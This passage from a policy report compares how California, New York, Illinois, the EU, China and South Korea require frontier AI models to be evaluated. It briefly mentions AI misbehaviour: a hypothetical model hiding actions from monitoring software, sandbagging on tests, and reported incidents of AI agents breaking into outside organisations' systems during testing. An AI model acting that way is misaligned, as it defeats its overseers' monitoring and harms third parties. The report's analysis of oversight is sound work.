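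Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require them to read those materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also gets only a redacted version under these provisions. Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, a company that never commissions an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. An unfavourable audit does not itself carry a penalty, though it would give the attorney general evidence that the company had broken its framework.

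The main provisions of the three laws compare as follows.

| Provision for large developers | Kind of duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Self-set duty | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Publish assessment summaries with each new model | Reporting duty | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Apparently from 1 January 2027 |
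| Report critical safety incidents | Reporting duty | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| File a disclosure statement | Reporting duty | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Undergo an outside audit | Check on the self-set and reporting duties | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Run a named test | Mandated evaluation standard | No | No | No |
| Hold back a model because of a test result | Release condition | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it |
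| Maximum civil penalty | | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The stricter law that California rejected

California nearly enacted a more demanding law in 2024. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, or using it for anything other than training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, which included mass casualties and certain kinds of damage of at least $500 million. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

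SB 1047 combined a general duty to evaluate models with a ban on releasing dangerous ones, but let developers choose the tests. It also required an annual outside audit of compliance with "this section". Illinois now uses the same phrase, but its section contains different duties. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company has followed a framework that it wrote itself, while an auditor under SB 1047 would have checked whether it had met the statutory duties to assess risk and withhold dangerous models.

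SB 1047 was more contentious because it would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of the bill's most controversial. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes that requirement.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill selected models. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in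 high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation based on empirical evidence of what AI systems could do.

Wiener replied that the veto left companies free to build an extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions from American policymakers. He said voluntary commitments were not enforceable. He denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis, pointing to the AI experts who had helped to write it. Supporters had argued throughout the debate that the largest developers had already promised to test for catastrophic risks, so the bill would mainly require them to keep that promise.

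Newsom's objection to size as a criterion does not explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test, but still does not cover small specialised models. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. A crude threshold arguably matters less when a law mainly requires disclosure than when it can forbid a release. This is a reasonable defence of signing SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, but it rests more on the burden each bill imposed than on how each selected models.

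Newsom commissioned an expert report when he vetoed SB 1047. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency and proposed independent model evaluations. SB 53 required transparency but left independent evaluation optional.

### One release under all three laws

Suppose Alder, the company with the 200 virology questions, releases a new model in all three states in April 2028. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $800 million in 2027, so it is a large frontier developer under all three laws. In its framework, Alder promises to test how well each model can help with pathogens, using a version that does not refuse questions, and to withhold any model that scores above 50%. Because its staff are short of time, they test only the customer version, which refuses many of the questions and scores 31%.

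In California, Alder must publish a summary of the assessment and its result by the time of release. Using the wrong version breaks Alder's framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for that, though the weakness of the test is not in itself a violation. If Alder also announced that it had followed its framework, that could be a further violation. But an outside reader who saw "31%, below our threshold" would have little reason to be suspicious, so the state might learn what happened only if an employee came forward.

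New York would treat the broken promise the same way. Because the state requires detail, Alder might have had to describe its test method more precisely in the framework, which would make the breach easier to prove. Alder would also need a current disclosure statement before operating the model there.

The problem is most likely to be discovered in Illinois, where Alder's auditor can see the unredacted framework and the necessary test records, and should notice that Alder did not test the version it had promised to test. Alder must then publish the finding within 30 days of receiving the report. But the audit is annual, and the law does not tie it to releases, so the public might have been using the model for months by then. If each state treated the skipped test as one first violation, Alder would owe at most $3 million, or less than 0.4% of its revenue.

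Three weeks after the release, Alder discovers that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary use, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Alder has 72 hours to report this to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report it to California. None of the three laws requires Alder to withdraw the model or test it again.

Now suppose that Alder had run the proper test and the model had scored 70%. Under its framework, Alder would have to hold the model back, and all three states could penalise it for releasing the model anyway. If Alder had promised only to "take the results into account", it could consider the 70%, publish an honest summary and release the model without breaking any of the three laws. Under SB 1047 and New York's original text, it would also have mattered whether the release created an unreasonable risk, however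 Alder had worded its promises.

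## What does European Union law require, and who decides whether an evaluation is good enough?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them but does not specify the tests. Each developer chooses its own, usually by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and decides whether the results justify a release. No official has to approve a model before it goes on the market, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can reject the developer's judgement afterwards, and the EU's courts can overrule the Commission.

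### Which models the rules cover

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights.

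Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, as CSIS points out. This only partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that size is a poor guide to danger, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

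The Act has no revenue test, so it would cover a well-funded start-up that falls outside most of the American state laws. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### From documenting tests to performing them

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. On their own, these provisions would have the usual weakness of a reporting duty, because a company that tested little would have little to document.

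Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act goes further and requires developers to evaluate any model with systemic risk, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. A developer that runs no evaluation breaks this rule even if its safety framework promised none. The duty applies even if the Commission has no evidence that a particular model is dangerous, so the Act avoids the circularity that held back American chemical testing for forty years.

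The Article does not list the dangers to test for, set a pass mark, specify who must do the testing or state that testing must come before release. It refers to standardised protocols, but researchers have agreed on few for frontier models. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and mentions both internal and independent external testing. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

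Article 55 also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not define how much risk is acceptable. A company could therefore run a sound test, get an alarming result and still dispute what the law requires it to do next.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's drafters left the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence of steps that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market.

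It begins with the developer's safety framework, which must be ready at least two weeks before release and which the AI Office receives without redactions. The developer then lists the risks that its model might create. Four are compulsory:

- helping people to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
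- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also consider other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, the developer describes how the harm might occur, evaluates the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

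The Code lets developers choose their own tests but sets demanding standards for them. Results must be accurate for the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. Testers must draw out the model's full ability and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They must also give the model tools like those its users will have.

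The people running the tests need relevant expertise, enough computing power and adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

All of this must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the method that developers accept as the best available. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

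Alder's 200 virology questions would fall short of these standards in several ways. If Alder had signed the Code, it would have to explain how its method met them, and could not simply reply that the law allowed it to choose its own method.

The developer must then decide whether to release the model. It must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable. It must add a safety margin to allow for weak tests and safeguards that fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It can't avoid this release condition by promising only to "take the results into account", as it can under the American state laws. But the developer sets the tiers and makes the decision, so it can still argue for a generous threshold.

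### When an outsider must test the model

The Code requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. One applies when the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

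The other exception covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. Any model released before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Smaller or cheaper models could often qualify for this exception, but a company's most capable new model seldom will, because it usually scores higher than its predecessors.

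An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management. The Code doesn't specify who should pay for the evaluation. An evaluator paid by the developer would probably still count as independent if it had many other clients, but probably not if it relied on that developer for most of its income.

During drafting, companies objected that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act. CSIS agrees that the Act permits outside evaluation but doesn't require it. It also reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". That is a good reason to require outside testing, but it doesn't resolve the legal objection. A developer that chooses another way to comply could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies Article 55.

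Outside scrutiny continues after release. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions on the market and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and their disclosure rules normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

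### What the AI Office receives

The developer reports the whole process to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It must give all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describe how testers ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. It must also include any available reports from external evaluators, or explain why none took part.

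For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office gets at least five random samples of what testers asked and how the model answered, and it can demand more. Even five samples could expose a weak test. Suppose Alder's model refused 40% of the virology questions. The chance that five random answers would include at least one refusal is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. An AI Office employee who saw a refusal might then ask whether the score of 31% measured the model's knowledge or its willingness to answer.

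The developer must submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market, which may leave no time for anyone to act on it before release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later, provided the developer sends an interim report without delay. The EPA, by contrast, gets at least 90 days' notice of a new chemical.

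Developers must update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This answers one question raised by the Boeing 737 MAX, which is who should reassess a product when its maker alters it, but the developer still judges whether the change is material. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove commercially sensitive details.

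### Signatories, non-signatories and missing standards

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. In September 2026 it listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed.

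The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law. For the first year, the European Commission promised not to fault signatories who had yet to carry out every commitment, so long as they worked towards full compliance. That concession ended on 2 August 2026.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, though the Commission would have to prove that they breached the Act rather than the Code.

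The Act treats the Code as an interim arrangement until the EU has harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard, unlike following the Code, gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

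No harmonised standard for evaluating frontier models appears to exist yet. The standards bodies have concentrated on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for recruitment or medical devices, and are late even with those. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, cites this delay as one reason for changing the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

If standards bodies fail to deliver the standards needed, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A developer that did not follow them would have to show that its methods were at least equivalent. Common specifications for evaluations would be the closest EU law could come to a mandated evaluation standard without new legislation.

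### The Commission's powers

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and has been able to use its full powers since 2 August 2026.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | When the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
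| Article 93 | Require a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When "necessary and appropriate", with a further condition for orders to reduce a risk |
| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently |

Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means, and test the model without relying on the developer's results. American state officials lack this power. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an evaluation by issuing a formal alert. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer is using only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market,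 so the claim in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release is doubtful as a general statement.

Unlike the EPA, the Commission has no express power to order a developer to run a particular test. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (which concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU) but does not mention Article 55. To require a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission must first carry out its own evaluation and find a "serious and substantiated concern". If the Commission thought Alder's test worthless, it could fine Alder for breaking Article 55, test the model itself or restrict its sale. These threats might persuade Alder to run a better test, much as the EPA's power to delay a new chemical persuaded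 some companies to supply data or withdraw.

EU fines would give a large company more reason to cooperate than the American penalties do. With revenue of $800 million, Alder would risk a fine of about $24 million, eight times the combined maximum penalty in California, New York and Illinois for skipping the same test. Refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers can bring a fine of the same size.

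The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's role to AI systems (finished products built around models, such as chatbots) where the same company makes both the model and the system. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates those systems.

### The first requests for information

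The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Several press reports combine the two, which gives the impression that the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies about safety tests.

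The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, companies have to answer a formal decision but not a simple request. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for AI systems but treats requests about general-purpose models as binding. That is consistent with Article 101, which allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. During tests over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

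The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she described requests for information as the usual first step and said investigations were also possible. As of early December, requests for information were the only publicly known use of the new powers.

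Virkkunen also said in Lisbon that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, but Article 55 contains no such requirement. The difference hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both signed the Code. If the Commission applied Virkkunen's reading to Meta, however, it would be enforcing a voluntary rule against a company that had declined it, and Meta would have a strong argument in court.

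The summer's incidents also raise the question of whether the Act applies to a developer's own tests. Legal experts disagree, according to Bot Mutiny. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

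The wording can support a compromise between the two positions. Once a developer puts a model on the market, Article 55 would cover the risks that arose during its development, but an experimental model that never leaves the company would stay outside the Act. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines that phrase as planned trials of AI systems, so it is a poor fit for agents that escape by accident and break into other companies' computers, even though those agents are acting in the real world.

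The Commission will also need people who can judge what the companies send it, which is a lesson from the Boeing inquiries. It has taken some steps to find them. Arab48 reports that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### The limits of EU power

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the Act's legal basis. Article 16 concerns data protection. Article 114, which matters more for model evaluations, allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly.

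Article 114 is broad, but it doesn't give the EU a general power to regulate business. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. A developer might make the same argument about evaluations, since few member states had laws on frontier models when the EU acted. The argument would probably fail, because the Court lets the EU prevent obstacles that are likely to emerge, and 27 different sets of testing rules would obstruct trade in models.

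Article 114 can also support decisions about individual products. Germany challenged a Commission power to require temporary measures against dangerous products, and the Court upheld the power in 1994. That judgment is a useful precedent for the power to withdraw a model. National security is a firmer limit on EU power, because the treaties leave it to the member states. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

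A measure must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary. The Court usually defers to the legislature on technical subjects and intervenes only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. In 2009 it upheld a requirement in the EU's chemicals law that companies register certain ingredients of plastics, despite complaints about the cost. A developer would have a better case against a particular test that could not measure the danger in question, but that challenge would leave the general duty to evaluate in place.

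The Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business, but the Court of Justice has held that public authorities may limit it in many ways for the public interest. In 2013 it upheld a rule that made broadcasters with exclusive rights to events let their competitors show short extracts for little payment. Two years earlier it had rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic, indefinitely and at its own expense, to protect copyright. Requiring an evaluation before each major release looks much more like the broadcasting rule than the filtering order, though it would begin to resemble the order if developers had to run every conceivable test continuously, whatever the risk.

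Trade secret protections limit how the Commission may use information more than what it may demand. It can ask for source code, but Article 78 requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect confidential business information. A company therefore can't refuse an evaluation merely because its model is secret. It could object to a demand for material irrelevant to compliance, or to weak security around a copy of its model.

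A developer can challenge a Commission decision addressed to it in the General Court, usually within two months, and can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. In the same case, it can argue that the relevant part of the Act is invalid. The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them.

In competition cases, the judges review technical questions by checking whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. They would probably do the same with an evaluation, but they would not test the model again. A developer could win by showing that the Commission's testers had used a faulty method or ignored contrary results. Suing does not suspend the decision, so a model that the Commission had ordered off the market would stay off it during the case unless a judge granted interim relief.

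## What do China, South Korea, Britain, Japan and Australia require?

China has the most prescriptive testing rules of these five countries, which set minimum numbers of questions and pass marks, but its tests mainly concern the content of a chatbot's answers. South Korea requires developers of very large models to assess their risks, though it has mostly suspended enforcement. Britain tests models only by agreement, and Japan's AI law carries no penalties. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to accept independent evaluation, but published no bill with the announcement.

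| Country | Duty to evaluate | Who runs the tests | Position in December 2026 | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Content tests with pass marks, as part of a filing process | The provider or an assessor it hires, and then officials | Filing rules in force since 15 August 2023, current test standard since 1 November 2025 | Refusal of the filing, or orders to correct or suspend the service |
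| South Korea | Identify, assess and reduce the risks of models above a compute threshold | The developer | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year | Up to 30 million won |
| Britain | None | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No bill on frontier models | None |
| Japan | None | The developer, if it chooses | AI Promotion Act fully in force since 1 September 2025 | None |
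| Australia | Proposed duties to manage serious risks and allow independent evaluation | The AI Safety Institute, under the plan | Announced on 10 November 2026 | "Significant penalties", with no amount given |

### China's filing system

China required assessments two years before the European Union did. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

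Because the Measures have no compute threshold, even a small company's public chatbot needs an assessment. But Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could keep a far more capable model for its own staff without one.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out what the assessment should contain, which the Measures don't specify. It is a technical document from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. A provider can assess itself or hire an outside assessor. Either way, it must record whether it conforms to each provision, attach evidence and include the results in the report it submits when it files. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign a self-assessment.

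The committee's document became the basis for a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), known as GB/T 45654-2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### The questions and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Its appendix on assessment methods gives the minimum number of test questions a provider should write for each risk.

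| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, obscenity, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
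| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The provider needs at least 2,000 of these questions. It also writes two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should not refuse. The second set must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China. The provider should update its questions at least once a month.

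To test the model, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the main set and has people check the answers. It repeats this with automatic checks, such as keyword searches or a classification model. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider then draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

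A provider also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that Chinese internet rules define. In a manual check of a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor any American state law contains figures like these. Such figures have the clear advantage that two officials looking at the same results should agree on whether the model passed. A sample of 1,000 is also large enough to be fairly precise. A model that gave acceptable answers to 88% of the questions in the full set would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of that size.

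The numbers are less informative about how difficult the questions are, because each provider writes its own. Two companies can both score 90% on tests of very different quality. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model during training and then testing it again. Its output-testing provisions do not require the provider to keep the final test questions separate from those it used in training.

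The pass mark also applies to the overall score across all the risks. Suppose a provider's 2,000 questions include 20 about one risk. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, so the model could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point.

The tests also differ from dangerous-capability evaluations in what they measure. The Chinese refusal test counts a refusal to answer a prohibited question as a success, whereas in Alder's virology test, refusals hid the model's capabilities. The Chinese approach makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what an ordinary user will see, but it provides little information about what a determined user could get from the model.

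### Is the Chinese standard binding?

The Standardization Administration of China classes the 2025 standard as recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. China's Standardization Law requires compliance with mandatory standards but only encourages companies to adopt recommended ones. The standard's main text sets the 90% pass mark for all providers, but the number of questions and the refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

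The duty to assess and file comes from the Interim Measures, which are binding. A provider that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow the standard, since the standard's introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Officials can therefore judge a provider's report against the standard, and a provider that uses another method has to persuade them that it works equally well.

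TC260's 2024 document expressly allowed a provider that failed a provision to show that another measure had the same effect, or to explain how it planned to comply later. The provider's report would then conclude that it had "partially" met the requirements. The document did not say that a partial result would prevent a filing, which left that decision to officials.

Chinese officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration was making companies submit their models to a review in which officials asked questions and checked the answers. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company had failed at first and needed months to pass. The 2022 rules on algorithms let a company file within ten working days of launching a service, but for public chatbots the process works much more like approval before release. By the end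 of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration.

In practice, China's system therefore combines a mandatory evaluation standard with a condition on release. The Interim Measures also let officials inspect a service and require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can apply the penalties in China's data and cybersecurity laws or, in serious cases, suspend the service.

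Officials may not enforce every detail. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the Standardization Administration of China text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Catastrophic risks in Chinese rules

In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But TC260 attached no test to this passage and left these dangers off the list of 31 risks. The passage does not appear in the 2025 standard's main requirements or list of risks.

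Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. Bomb-making instructions, for example, might fall under promoting terrorism or endangering other people's health. But the standard contains no uplift study, no test of whether an AI agent can break into computer systems, and no alignment evaluation of whether a model resists control.

Chinese officials have given more attention to these dangers in voluntary guidance. In September 2025 the same committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommends safeguards. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but prescribes no test for frontier models. China has shown that a government can make a filing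 depend on test results, and it could use the same process for tests of dangerous capabilities.

### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act addresses the most capable models. The Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, a report in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, explains that the safety duties respond to the risk of highly advanced AI escaping human control.

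Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. They must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The article therefore combines a general duty to evaluate with a duty to report. Companies choose how to assess the risks unless the ministry prescribes a method, and the article doesn't require the minister's approval before release.

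The duties apply only to AI that was trained using at least 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and risks having a broad and serious impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission to the ministry by the software industry group BSA, discusses these conditions in detail.

The third condition could cause a problem like the one that held back chemical testing in the United States. A company could avoid the assessment by arguing that its model poses no broad and serious risk, even though the assessment might show otherwise. The minister can reduce this problem by setting clear criteria. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft under which the minister would publish criteria based on the state of the technology and the degree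 of risk.

In January the South Korean government told reporters that no model in the world met the conditions. That may be out of date, because Epoch AI had listed three models above the compute threshold by May. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, so a foreign developer with users there could have to comply.

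Some Korean companies doubt that computation is a good measure of danger. In ZDNet Korea's *규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026), an industry representative said that a model above the threshold is not necessarily dangerous to society and that the law needs another criterion as well. The ministry replied that the threshold was one way to prepare for future risks and not an absolute test. That reply fits the Act, which has two other conditions, but they are much harder to apply than a count of operations.

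### What Korean developers must submit

The Act leaves the details of the assessment and the report to a ministerial notice. The ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, seven months after the duties took effect. Until the ministry finalises the notice, a company can't be sure how much detail it must give about its tests.

The draft would count all computation used in training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but companies could exclude computation that did not materially improve performance. A company that substantially modified someone else's model and brought it within the rules would take on all the duties. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that such a company might know little about how the original developer had trained or tested the model. It proposed limiting the company's duty to the risks its own changes create. That would be fairer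 to the company, but if the original model was below the threshold, nobody would have a duty to assess the risks from its original training.

The draft would also require a company to report each safety incident three times, starting within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would describe its first response within seven days of that initial report and give the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a recurrence within 15 days. BSA called these deadlines too short and warned that the vague definition of an incident might lead companies to assess fewer risks so that they would have fewer incidents to report. President Biden's order created the same perverse incentive because companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run.

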